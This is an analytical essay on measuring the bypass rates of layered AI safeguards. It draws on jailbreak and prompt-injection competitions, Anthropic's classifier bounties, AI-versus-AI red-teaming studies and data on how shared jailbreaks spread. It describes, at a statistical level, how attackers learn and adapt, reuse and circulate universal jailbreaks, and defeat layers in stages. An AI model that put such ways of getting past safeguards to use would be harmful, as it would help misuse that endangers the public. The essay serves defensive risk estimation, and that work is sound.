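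Even with these reservations, the experiment shows how misleading a marginal rate can be for the second of two barriers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped 99% of the attempts that participants aimed at it. But the other models, used as a second filter after Opus 4.5, would have stopped only 19% to 56% of these 44 attacks, depending on the model.

That second filter is hypothetical, because the barriers were alternative models and nobody had to beat one to reach another. A developer's classifiers differ more from its model than two models trained to refuse the same things differ from each other, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off any such classifiers. The rerun also used each attack unchanged, whereas a person who fails at a second layer can revise the attack and try again.

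The rerun also tracked attacks rather than their authors. The table shows that attack text that beats a strong model tends to work against other models, but not that its author would write a good attack on a new target. Selection for skilled authors matters most when one person has to get past several different layers.

Prompt injection also differs from misuse because the attacker is a third party hijacking someone else's agent, so banning the user's account or checking the user's identity does little to stop the attacker. In misuse, the attacker is the user and has to get past those layers too. The competition also gave participants more information than most real hijackers would have, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger.

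### Red-teaming Anthropic's classifiers

The tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are closer to misuse, because the people attacking the model were its users. Anthropic invited 405 of the roughly 800 people who applied to the first programme. One of its own models scored most of the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and most of those invited had tried to jailbreak a model before.

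Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400, although the estimate relies partly on participants' own reports.

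Participants sent in 113 reports, of which Anthropic analysed 85. Nine of these answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and none answered all ten. When answers had to match an unguarded model's detail, even the best participant answered only six questions across all their reports. However, the classifiers were unusually strict and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Some of the highest scores also came from gaming the automated grading, so those answers were less useful than the scores suggest.

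Anthropic then used the best participant's result in a simple model of a long scientific project. In the model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the other steps. If a project needs ten such answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

Starting from the strongest attacker avoids one error of the product rule, because there is no mixed population to average over. But the steps may still not be independent. A jailbreak that works on several questions would raise the chance of getting every answer, perhaps by a lot. Differences in difficulty between questions would lower that chance, because if the outcomes are independent, ten uneven chances that average 60% have a lower product than ten chances of 60% each. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports answering the easiest one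 at half detail and only four answering the hardest.

The eight questions in the public demo of February 2025 were successive levels. Anthropic mentions four people who passed all eight and two who passed question seven but not question eight. So four of the six people who passed question seven, or 67%, also passed the last one. The number of people who passed fell from 339 at question one to six at question seven, an average pass rate of about 51% per question.

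The 67% is the pass rate among participants who reached question eight, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from selection. That depends on how many of the 339 could have passed question eight if they had started there. At least 1.2% could, because four people did pass it. If the true figure were close to 1.2%, selection by the earlier questions would have raised the pass rate more than fiftyfold. If half of the participants could have passed it, question eight was easy and selection made little difference. Competitions with levels don't usually settle this, because people who get stuck early never try the later levels.

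The sample is also only six people, so the true conditional rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The early counts may be slightly wrong too. Kowatek's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, a post from the start of the demo, mentions reports of an interface bug that let people move up levels without a jailbreak.

Another reason not to treat the eight questions as eight layers is that the same classifiers guarded all of them, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. Someone who had worked out how to get past the classifiers for question five had already solved part of question six. But one of the four people who passed all eight questions still had to substantially change a jailbreak for some of them.

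The order of events doesn't separate skill from learning either. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and four people did in the last two. The Decoder (2025) reported that the first success came after about 300,000 messages. The successful participants may have been better from the start or learned more during the week. They may also have tried harder to win the cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day.

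Anthropic's 2026 results for its later systems have the same limits. One system uses a small classifier to screen every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Against the final production system, they found one in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Finding it took 30 hours.

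With such small numbers, these rates are hard to compare with the older system's 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the new system were no better and vulnerabilities turned up at random, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also cites the longer search for the first vulnerability as evidence that the new system is better, but the length of that search also depends on who was looking.

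Of the 13 attacks on the older system that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, four (about 31%) got answers to all eight at half the detail of an unguarded model. Most attempts against the system got no answers, so partial success is a strong sign that an attack could go further. As in the demo, however, this describes one attack against one set of classifiers.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with the two classifiers, so who takes part matters a good deal. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a team that has spent two years looking for universal jailbreaks with most of the leading AI developers, including Anthropic. The team found several attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and helped to fix them. A rate per query from the bounty programme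 can't predict how well such a team will do, because the team has experience that most participants lack.

Bounty programmes also don't measure the marginal bypass rate for the general public. Anthropic chose applicants for their skill and then counted only those who had sent several queries and met some resistance. Like the attackers who reach a later layer, this group had already been filtered, so its bypass rate may be closer to the conditional rate at that layer than to the marginal rate among everyone who tries. A developer who applied the bounty rate to ordinary users would overstate the risk from them, but could still understate the risk from specialists.

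### AI models as attackers

Human competitions rarely measure skill before the attacks begin, so they can't easily show whether ability causes success. Researchers can measure an AI attacker's ability first. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one model tried to jailbreak another. The researchers first removed the attacking models' refusals, so that unwillingness to help wouldn't look like inability.

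Each attacker used up to four automated methods that imitate how people try to persuade a chatbot, with up to 25 tries for each harmful request. Panfilov and colleagues measured success as the share of the 50 requests that the target eventually answered, using the best method for each pairing of attacker and target. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

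More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.8. The advantage held across a wide range of targets, which supports the premise that one underlying trait can help against several barriers. But the targets were again alternatives, so no attacker had to get past several in a row.

Success also depended on the gap between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues express an exam score p as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Across most of the targets, the typical relationship was

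log-odds of success = 1.73 × δ − 0.79.

When attacker and target have the same exam score, this gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 62%, about the best in the study, succeeds 71% of the time against a target that scores 38%. If the two models swap roles, the success rate falls to 8%.

The slope of 1.73 makes it possible to estimate how much selection such differences could produce. When success is rare, it is roughly proportional to e^(1.73δ), so a small rise in capability multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor. Suppose that attackers' capability, measured in log-odds, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that two equally strong layers both respond to it in this way. If nothing else links the layers, the product rule understates the joint bypass rate by a factor of about

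e^((1.73σ)²).

With σ = 0.5, roughly the difference between scoring 50% and 62% on the exam, the factor is about 2. With σ = 1, roughly the difference between 50% and 73%, it is about 20. The factor of 20 holds only for extremely strong layers, because no attacker's chance of success can exceed 100%. The estimate also applies a curve fitted to AI models to a population of attackers, so it shows only that the error depends heavily on the spread of ability. The factor for the first two layers in the example with 1,000 attackers was about 16.

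A model's capability only partly predicts how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. In the prompt-injection competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and with 13 models the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Dziemian and colleagues found that the developer and its training methods mattered more than capability. The gap in exam scores is therefore more useful for comparing attackers than for judging how strong a particular layer is.

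It is also unclear how far the result applies to people. The automated attackers worked on each harmful request separately, while people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. Panfilov and colleagues point out that special training could make a model a much better attacker without raising its exam score. Someone with modest ability could also use a capable model to write attacks, so their skill at the first layer would have little to do with their own ability.

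An attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology, philosophy and health than to its scores in science and engineering. The differences were modest, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, and a correlation across models doesn't show that persuasion makes the attacks work. But if persuasion does make them work, there is more reason to doubt that skill with prompts carries over to laboratory work, the last step of a misuse attempt.

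## What attackers learn while getting past a layer

Attackers can also get better during an attack. Someone who spends a week getting past a model's refusals learns how the model reacts to different kinds of request, and may build tools that also help against the next layer. This learning raises conditional bypass rates, but so does selection, in which the people who reach the later layers were strong from the start. We therefore can't tell from the rates alone which is at work.

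### Two explanations for the same numbers

Economists have the same difficulty with unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this true state dependence if being unemployed itself changes a person's prospects. He calls it spurious state dependence if people already differed in ways nobody measured, so that past unemployment only shows who was prone to it. Learning by attackers corresponds to true state dependence, and selection among them to spurious state dependence.

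Heckman illustrates the difference with urns. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. Under selection, the urns start with different mixtures of red and black balls, and the mixtures never change. Under learning, everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn.

The two processes can give identical results. In the earlier beta distribution example, attackers had different but fixed chances, and the conditional bypass rates at three layers were 1%, 10% and 17.5%. The same rates arise if every attacker starts with an identical urn of 1 red ball and 99 black ones, and gains ten red balls after each red draw. For an attacker who has drawn red at every earlier layer, the chance of drawing red is 1 in 100 at the first layer, 11 in 110 at the second and 21 in 120 at the third.

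Heckman recounts that early researchers studying accident-prone workers tried to separate the two explanations using only the number of accidents each person had, and failed. In 1951, Bates and Neyman showed that separating them requires a record of each person's history over time. Even a full history may not be enough. If a black draw also adds ten black balls to the urn, every possible sequence of successes and failures is exactly as likely under learning as it is in the population with fixed, beta-distributed success rates. Researchers then need to know something besides the outcomes, such as how skilled people were beforehand.

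Both processes often occur together. Heckman studied whether married women had jobs, and found that past work made current work more likely for women past their childbearing years, even after allowing for differences between them. But methods that did not properly allow for those differences greatly overstated the effect. A regression that pools everyone and assumes they all start from the same point attributes some of the differences between people to their experience. Likewise, a developer who pools attackers' records would mistake some of the effect of talent for the effect of practice.

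Heckman also found that unmeasured differences between women faded over time, so choices made further apart were less closely related. Some of an attacker's advantages, such as a stolen account or plenty of free time, may fade too. If a biological attack takes months, as Anthropic expects, getting past a refusal in the first week may only weakly predict which attackers are still well placed at the end.

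### Why the remedy depends on the answer

Heckman cared about the distinction because it matters for policy. If unemployment deprives people of useful work experience, as the economist Edmund Phelps argued, a short-term programme that keeps them in work also lowers unemployment years later. But the programme has no lasting effect if some people are simply more prone to unemployment.

If selection explains the high conditional rates, the developer should strengthen the later layers against the most capable attackers and test those layers with similarly capable people. Making the earlier layers less informative would change little. If learning explains the rates, the information the earlier layers reveal matters a great deal, and the developer can choose to reveal less.

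Learning also means that adding a layer can make the system weaker. Selection alone could never do this, because a new layer would only remove attackers. Suppose that all attackers are equally able and 10% of them would get past a certain classifier. The developer adds an easy layer in front of it. Half of the attackers get past the easy layer, and the practice raises their chance of passing the classifier to 30%, so 15% now get through both. This example is invented, and practice would have to more than double attackers' chances at the classifier to outweigh the half who drop out.

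### Experiments that could separate them

The cleanest test of whether people learn from layer 1 would split a large group in two at random. One half would go straight to layer 2. The other half would try layer 1 first, and then all of them, including those who failed, would try layer 2. If people learn from layer 1, the half that practised on it would do better overall at layer 2. If layer 1 only separates stronger attackers from weaker ones, both halves would do equally well, although those who got past layer 1 would do better than those who didn't.

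This test needs a lot of people when the first layer is strong. In the example with 1,000 attackers, 2.27% got past the first layer, and 37% of those got past the second. If learning caused the whole increase, the practised half would have a 3.1% success rate at layer 2, compared with 2.3% for the other half. The difference is small because so few people got past layer 1. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the test would need about 6,500 people in each half. If half of the people got past layer 1 and learned just as much from it, about 50 in each half would be enough, though people may learn less from an easier layer.

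Another approach is to recruit attackers who are as alike as possible. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, did this for a pilot experiment in which students tried to break into a real network of 22 workstations. They wanted 10 to 15 final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. They chose people with similar expertise because they did not know how to include expertise in a measure of effort. A uniform group leaves less room for selection, so a success rate that rises during the experiment is more likely to reflect learning. But such a group can't show how much real attackers differ.

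Most competitions do neither of these things. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which people tried to make language models disobey their instructions. In a practice area, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of about 42,000 official submissions. Practice may explain part of the difference, but competitors would naturally submit prompts that had already worked, and the people who submitted the most may have been the best from the start. Comparing each person's early and later practice prompts would help separate these explanations.

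### Repeated attempts

An attacker can benefit from trying again without learning anything. In the prompt-injection competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). The chance reaches 50% after 139 attempts and 90% after 460.

Real attempts are not independent, so success rates can be higher or lower than independence predicts. If attackers differ in ability, most of those who fail 100 times probably had little chance of succeeding. For example, if the chance per attempt varies across attackers according to a beta distribution with the same 0.5% average and a wide spread (a = 0.05 and b = 9.95), only about 12% succeed within 100 attempts, compared with 39% if every attacker has a 0.5% chance. Those who fail all 100 attempts have an average chance of 0.045% on the next one.

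Attackers who learn from failure become more likely to succeed on the next attempt, even if they learn only to avoid repeating mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of 200 options works and the attacker never retries one that failed. The chance of success within 100 attempts is 50%. If all 100 fail, the chance on the next attempt is 1%, twice what it was on the first.

Selection and learning both raise the bypass rate from one layer to the next. Over repeated attempts at a single layer, however, learning raises the success rate per attempt while selection lowers it. If the rate rises, attackers are probably learning fast enough to outweigh selection. A falling rate is compatible with either explanation. The rate can also rise without any learning if the weakest attackers give up early, so researchers should compare the same people at the start and at the end.

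*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 3% succeeded. On a subset of the data, the researchers could trigger 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one query, depending on the model, so these attacks were far better than the average attempt. With ten queries, they could trigger close to 100% for most models. This is roughly what independent attempts would give, which is between 89% and nearly 100%. If some behaviours had been out of reach, the share would have levelled off lower. The models were from 2025, so a developer today would need to repeat the measurement.

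### A lock that clicks

How much protection a layer adds depends on what a failed attempt reveals. Imagine a thief trying random settings on a lock with three dials, each with 200 positions. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is right, the thief can leave that dial alone and work on the next. Each dial takes 200 tries on average, so the whole lock takes an average of 600.

If the lock is silent and opens only when all three dials are right at once, each try has a one in 8 million chance, so the thief needs 8 million tries on average. Keeping a list of failed positions would halve the average for both locks. The two locks have the same number of dials and the same chance per dial, but the silent one takes about 13,000 times as many tries. The product rule, applied to rates per try, describes the silent lock.

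To get past layered safeguards one at a time, an attacker has to be able to tell when a layer has given way, and whatever beat it has to work again while the attacker deals with the next one. A thief opening a lock with several dials has both advantages if each dial clicks when it is set correctly and then stays right. Knowing that an attempt got past the first layer is useless if it succeeded by pure luck and can't be repeated.

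The table covers cases between these extremes, where the attacker always knows which layers they have beaten, but a method that has beaten a layer works again only some of the time. If it works 50% of the time, for example, the first layer takes 200 tries, the second takes 400 because half of the tries fail at the first layer, and the third takes 800.

| How often a method that beat a layer works again | Average tries to get past all three layers |
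|---|---|
| Always | 600 |
| 50% of the time | 1,400 |
| 10% of the time | 22,200 |
| 0.5% of the time (pure luck) | about 8 million |

Partial feedback is another intermediate case. If the lock clicks only for the first dial, the thief needs 200 tries for that dial and 40,000 for the other two together. A third layer adds 200 tries if attackers can tell when they have beaten it, but multiplies the work by 200 if they can't and have to beat it together with the others.

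In 2011, researchers noticed a flaw in Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a feature of home routers that let people join a network by entering an eight-digit PIN. The CERT Coordination Center's security notice, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), explains that the design let an attacker know when the first half of the PIN was correct. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, calculated that this cut the number of tries from 100 million to 11,000, with 10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second. The second half needs fewer because its last digit is a checksum calculated from the others. Many routers also had no proper lockout after repeated wrong guesses, which made the attack much more practical.

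### Measuring security by effort

Counting tries is a crude way to measure an attacker's work, since one person may spend a minute on a try and another a week. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by the effort it takes to breach it. They argued that time to failure, which reliability engineers use for machines, is the wrong measure for security because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Effort could include money, hours, experience, ability, time spent studying a different system beforehand, and even the size of a bribe.

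If E is the effort needed for the next breach, their security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the chance that the system survives an attack of effort e. The bypass rate at that level of effort is then 1 − R(e). A layer has a whole curve of bypass rates, one for each amount of effort, and a single published rate is one point on it.

Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which makes success per unit of effort fall as an attack goes on, but learning from failures makes it rise. The two effects might cancel out and leave a constant rate. Littlewood and colleagues had no data to test this and called for experiments. They also raised the possibility that some systems would never be breached, however much effort an attacker put in.

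Another of their questions concerns how to add up the work of several attackers. If attackers are alike and success comes purely at random at a constant rate λ, then after attackers 1 to n have spent efforts e₁ to eₙ, the chance that nobody has succeeded is

exp(−λ(e₁ + ... + eₙ)).

Under this formula, 100 people who work for one hour each are as dangerous as one person who works for 100 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable, and learning is a good reason to doubt it, because a person or team builds up knowledge while working. Participants in Anthropic's public demo averaged roughly 11 hours each, but the one jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from its newer system took 100 hours to find. Red-teaming made up of many short efforts could easily miss an attack like that, even if the total hours are large.

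Intrusion experiments from the 1990s give some evidence about how the rate of breaches changes during an attack. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) suggests that attacks have three phases. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, much more common in the standard phase, when attackers use known methods, and rare again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson's companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), draws on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system. It adds that breaches in the learning phase result more from luck than from deliberate action.

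During the standard phase, the time between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as it would if the success rate were constant. So practice appears to have helped the students most at the beginning, and once they knew the standard methods, past breaches did not noticeably speed up later ones. Jonsson and Olovsson present the three phases as a hypothesis, and students attacking a 1990s computer system differ greatly from people trying to get past an AI developer's classifiers. If the pattern holds more widely, a short test of a new safeguard would mostly sample the learning phase and underestimate the bypass rate.

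Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. The first breach can therefore take a lot of effort, while later breaches of the same kind take almost none.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, worked out how much extra effort a second barrier requires in a simple system that controls an electric motor through three communication channels. Messages on each channel are encrypted, and an attacker has to find the keys to two channels to send false commands. If each channel has its own key and the attacker can test a share τ of all possible keys, the chance of finding one particular key is τ, and the chance of finding two is about τ²/2.

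The attacker's best strategy is to work on one channel until they find its key, then move to the next. Each wrong key they rule out makes the next guess on that channel slightly more likely to be right, so switching early wastes that progress. This strategy requires the attacker to know when a key is right, which is easy in this system because a correctly decrypted message contains a valid checksum.

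Gashi and colleagues found that the protection a second key adds depends on how much success the attacker wants. An attacker who accepts a 2% chance needs almost ten times as much effort to find two keys as to find one. A 20% chance takes a little over three times as much effort, and certainty takes only twice as much. A second barrier therefore deters attackers who would settle for a small chance more than it hinders those who can search everything.

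An attacker with enough effort to test 10% of the keys has a 10% chance of finding one key and a 0.5% chance of finding two. The product rule would give 1% for finding both, which is too high because effort spent on the first key is no longer available for the second. But Gashi and colleagues assume that finding the first key teaches the attacker nothing about the second, and they note that in other cases it might. If the first key halved the search for the second, the chance of finding both would be 1%, matching the product rule. If it cut the search to a tenth, the chance would be 5%. In this model, the product rule understates the risk only when learning saves the attacker more than half of the work on the next barrier.

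### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Repeated attempts and learning also undermine the marginal bypass rates that are multiplied together. A rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is correct for that list but not for an adaptive attacker, who drops the methods that fail and concentrates on those that work.

Suppose a list of attacks contains ten types in equal numbers. A layer stops every attack of nine types and half of the attacks of the tenth, so its bypass rate on the list is 5%. An attacker who discovers the weak spot will use only the tenth type, and half of those attempts will get through. Even before accounting for dependence between layers, the 5% that the developer multiplies by the other layers' rates is ten times too low. Measuring the bypass rate for each type of attack would at least have exposed the weakness.

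Reliability engineers can test a program on inputs drawn from an operational profile, which lists how often each kind of input occurs in use. Littlewood and colleagues argued in 1993 that security has no fixed profile, because attackers abandon exhausted ideas and sometimes invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined before.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered set of safeguards on clearly harmful requests. The safeguards let through none of the non-adaptive attacks, but 71% of attacks that took on the layers in stages. Correcting for correlation cannot fix a measured rate of zero, because the joint rate calculated from it is zero however the layers depend on each other.

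Fixed lists are still useful because they take little effort to use and let a developer run exactly the same test on two versions of a model. The success rate among adaptive attackers is more useful for estimating risk, but it means little unless the developer also reports how much effort the attackers spent and what feedback they received. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, for example, participants had real-time feedback.

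Repeating such a competition keeps the attacks up to date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, reports that Gray Swan has run its prompt-injection competition repeatedly since late 2025, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios as difficult as the tasks frontier models can now do. But a lower success rate in a later round could mean that the models improved or that fewer skilled people took part, and returning participants bring what they learned in earlier rounds. Including some unchanged models in every round would help separate these effects.

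## Reuse and sharing of discovered jailbreaks

Attackers can also reuse jailbreaks that others have discovered. An expert may spend days on a prompt that gets past a model's refusals and classifiers, but once the expert shares it, a novice can paste it in a few seconds.

A shared jailbreak can give many novices much of an expert's ability to bypass safeguards. Their attacks then succeed or fail together because they use the same prompt. Bypasses become correlated across attackers as well as across layers, and an average bypass rate shows neither correlation.

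### A model of sharing

The number of novices who benefit depends on five quantities:

- d, the number of jailbreaks discovered in a year that get past every layer
- s, the share of these that their finders publish
- t, the time the developer takes to repair a published jailbreak, as a fraction of a year
- c, the share of attackers who come across it while it works
- r, the share of those attackers for whom it works

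Suppose that attackers arrive evenly through the year, that each attacks at only one point in it, and that two published jailbreaks rarely circulate at once. The share of attackers who get through with a borrowed jailbreak is then about

d × s × t × c × r.

In the example with 1,000 attackers, each of the 940 novices has a probability of 0.005³, or about one in 8 million, of getting past all three layers without help. Suppose people discover two universal jailbreaks a year and publish one of them, and the developer takes 18 days to fix it, or 5% of a year. If 20% of novices come across the published jailbreak and it works for 90% of those, then 5% × 20% × 90% = 0.9% of novices get through. That is 8.5 novices a year, compared with 0.0001 without it.

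Sharing raises the number of successful attackers from 5.5 to about 14.5, even if skilled attackers and experts find the published jailbreak no more often than novices do. Novices, who rarely succeeded before, now make up 58% of successful attackers.

When novices share a jailbreak, sorting attackers by skill no longer corrects the product rule, even though all the novices have the same skill. The shared jailbreak raises the share of novices who get past any one layer to 1.4%. Multiplying the rates for the three layers gives 0.0026 novices a year who get past all of them, instead of the correct 8.5. Among novices who get past the first layer, 65% also get past the second, and 99.7% of those get past the third. A developer could easily mistake these conditional rates for a sign of skill.

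Sharing a jailbreak passes on only the skill contained in the prompt, so a novice who copies one still has to do the experiments without an expert's help. If the third layer is laboratory work, which 2.27% of people get through in the earlier version of the example, sharing still roughly doubles the number who succeed at every layer, from 0.19 to about 0.39 a year.

### Why an annual average misleads

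All 8.5 novices who succeed do so during the 18 days when the jailbreak works. In that period, 18% of the novices who attack succeed, or about one every two days. Almost none succeed during the rest of the year, so the annual average of 0.9% doesn't reflect the success rate in either period.

Occasional tests will probably miss the dangerous period. A team that checks the safeguards on one random day, using whatever jailbreaks are public at the time, has a 95% chance of finding nothing, and a team that checks once a quarter still has an 80% chance of finding nothing all year. Staff who review suspicious accounts have an average of one successful novice to catch about every six weeks over the year, but one every two days during the 18 dangerous days.

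Successes also cluster by year. If finders publish at random times, averaging one jailbreak a year, 37% of years have no published jailbreak and 26% have two or more. A year with none is therefore little help in predicting how many will be published the next year.

The figure of 8.5 depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Novices who get through in a year |
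|---|---|
| No change | 8.5 |
| The developer repairs the jailbreak in 9 days instead of 18 | 4.2 |
| After the repair, the jailbreak still works for 5% of those who try it | 17 |
| The jailbreak circulates privately all year and reaches 1% of novices | 8.5 |
| Novices stay interested all year and attack when a jailbreak appears | 169 |

A partly fixed jailbreak can do as much damage over the rest of the year as it did in the original 18 days, because attackers can still use the weakened version. A private jailbreak can be as dangerous as a public one if it lasts long enough to make up for reaching fewer people.

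The formula also multiplies averages, so it has the same weakness as the product rule. An easy jailbreak probably works for more people and spreads further, which biases the formula's estimate downward. But a widely shared jailbreak is also easier for the developer to notice, which biases the estimate upward.

### How jailbreaks have circulated

*Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreak prompts collected from public forums, grouped similar prompts into families and traced where each family appeared. Most families started on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and spread from there. They usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. A developer who fixed a jailbreak within 18 days would, on average, have done so before it reached websites, but forum readers could already have used it.

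This pattern began to change in September 2023, when more jailbreak families appeared on websites that collect prompts. Some users packaged a jailbreak with a model and offered the combination as a service, so customers didn't even have to paste in a prompt.

Prompt families from Discord took longer to spread, perhaps because users wanted to limit sharing. Some explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. As in the table's private case, they accepted that fewer people would see the prompts so that the prompts would keep working longer.

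*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024. People uploaded prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and users voted on whether they worked. The site listed the prompts with the most net votes first, so a novice did not need the skill to tell a good jailbreak from a bad one.

Those sites date from the first years of public chatbots, and developers have since added much stronger safeguards, but there is still evidence that attackers share what they know. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. Such training spreads a method rather than a fixed prompt, so blocking one prompt would not stop the method from working.

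Attacks in circulation may also work poorly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested hidden instructions found on public web pages against several groups of models. The instructions worked in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% on closed-source models. In the example, if a shared jailbreak worked for 1% of novices instead of 90%, only 0.09 novices a year would get through. However, prompt injections differ from misuse jailbreaks, and nobody had ranked these by how well they worked, as JailbreakChat's users did with its jailbreaks.

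### The cost of finding one in 2026

The difference in effort between finding a jailbreak and copying it depends on the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI with a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, which covered cyberattacks and weapons that can cause mass casualties.

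Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With the toolkit, finding one universal jailbreak would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the two stronger models, it would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists among the combinations.

An experienced red-teamer then picked 500 combinations by hand. Of these, 385 were universal against Grok, 12 times the rate for random combinations, and 231 were universal against Gemini, 26 times the random rate. Anyone with the expert's list would get the same results without the expertise. Timm and colleagues leave details of the successful jailbreaks out of the public report and share them on request with governments, developers and established security researchers.

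The low prices for the weaker models are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which is itself a way of passing on expertise. They therefore don't show that a novice could find a jailbreak alone, or that sharing makes little difference for those models. The techniques in the toolkit are less of an obstacle, since a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of searching, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work.

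FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, so its test understates what a determined expert can do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that the institute's experts found for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

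The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent. The article says OpenAI's system card reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and put mitigations in place. The FAR.AI test, which used a fixed set of attacks, found no universal cyber jailbreaks in the same model.

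Safeguards have still made jailbreaks slower to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in December 2025 that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though his team had broken every system it tested. A novice who gives up after one evening won't spend seven hours finding a jailbreak, but hundreds of people can use one that an expert has found. Against well-defended models, the number of novices who get through therefore depends mostly on whether people who find jailbreaks publish them and how quickly the developer responds.

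### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

Software security has a longer record of how attacks spread once a method is public. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws not yet publicly disclosed. They searched data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited were disclosed.

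"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, and up to 30 months, before the flaws became public. Most reached few computers, with exceptions such as the Stuxnet worm. Attackers who knew about a flaw generally used it sparingly against chosen targets.

After each flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks exploiting it increased 2 to 100,000 times, and the number of different malicious files exploiting it increased 183 to 85,000 times. Bilge and Dumitras think the growth in files is more likely to have come from other malware writers reusing proven exploits than from attackers merely repackaging the same files.

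The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Antivirus software can only recognise an attack once it has been updated to look for it, so some of the increase may reflect better detection. The count of 18 flaws also excludes many highly targeted attacks and attacks that work through websites, which their method could not detect.

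Disclosure also prompted new attacks quickly. Excluding zero-day attacks, 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited were first attacked within 30 days of disclosure. A developer who takes 30 days to respond to a published jailbreak risks attackers using it before then.

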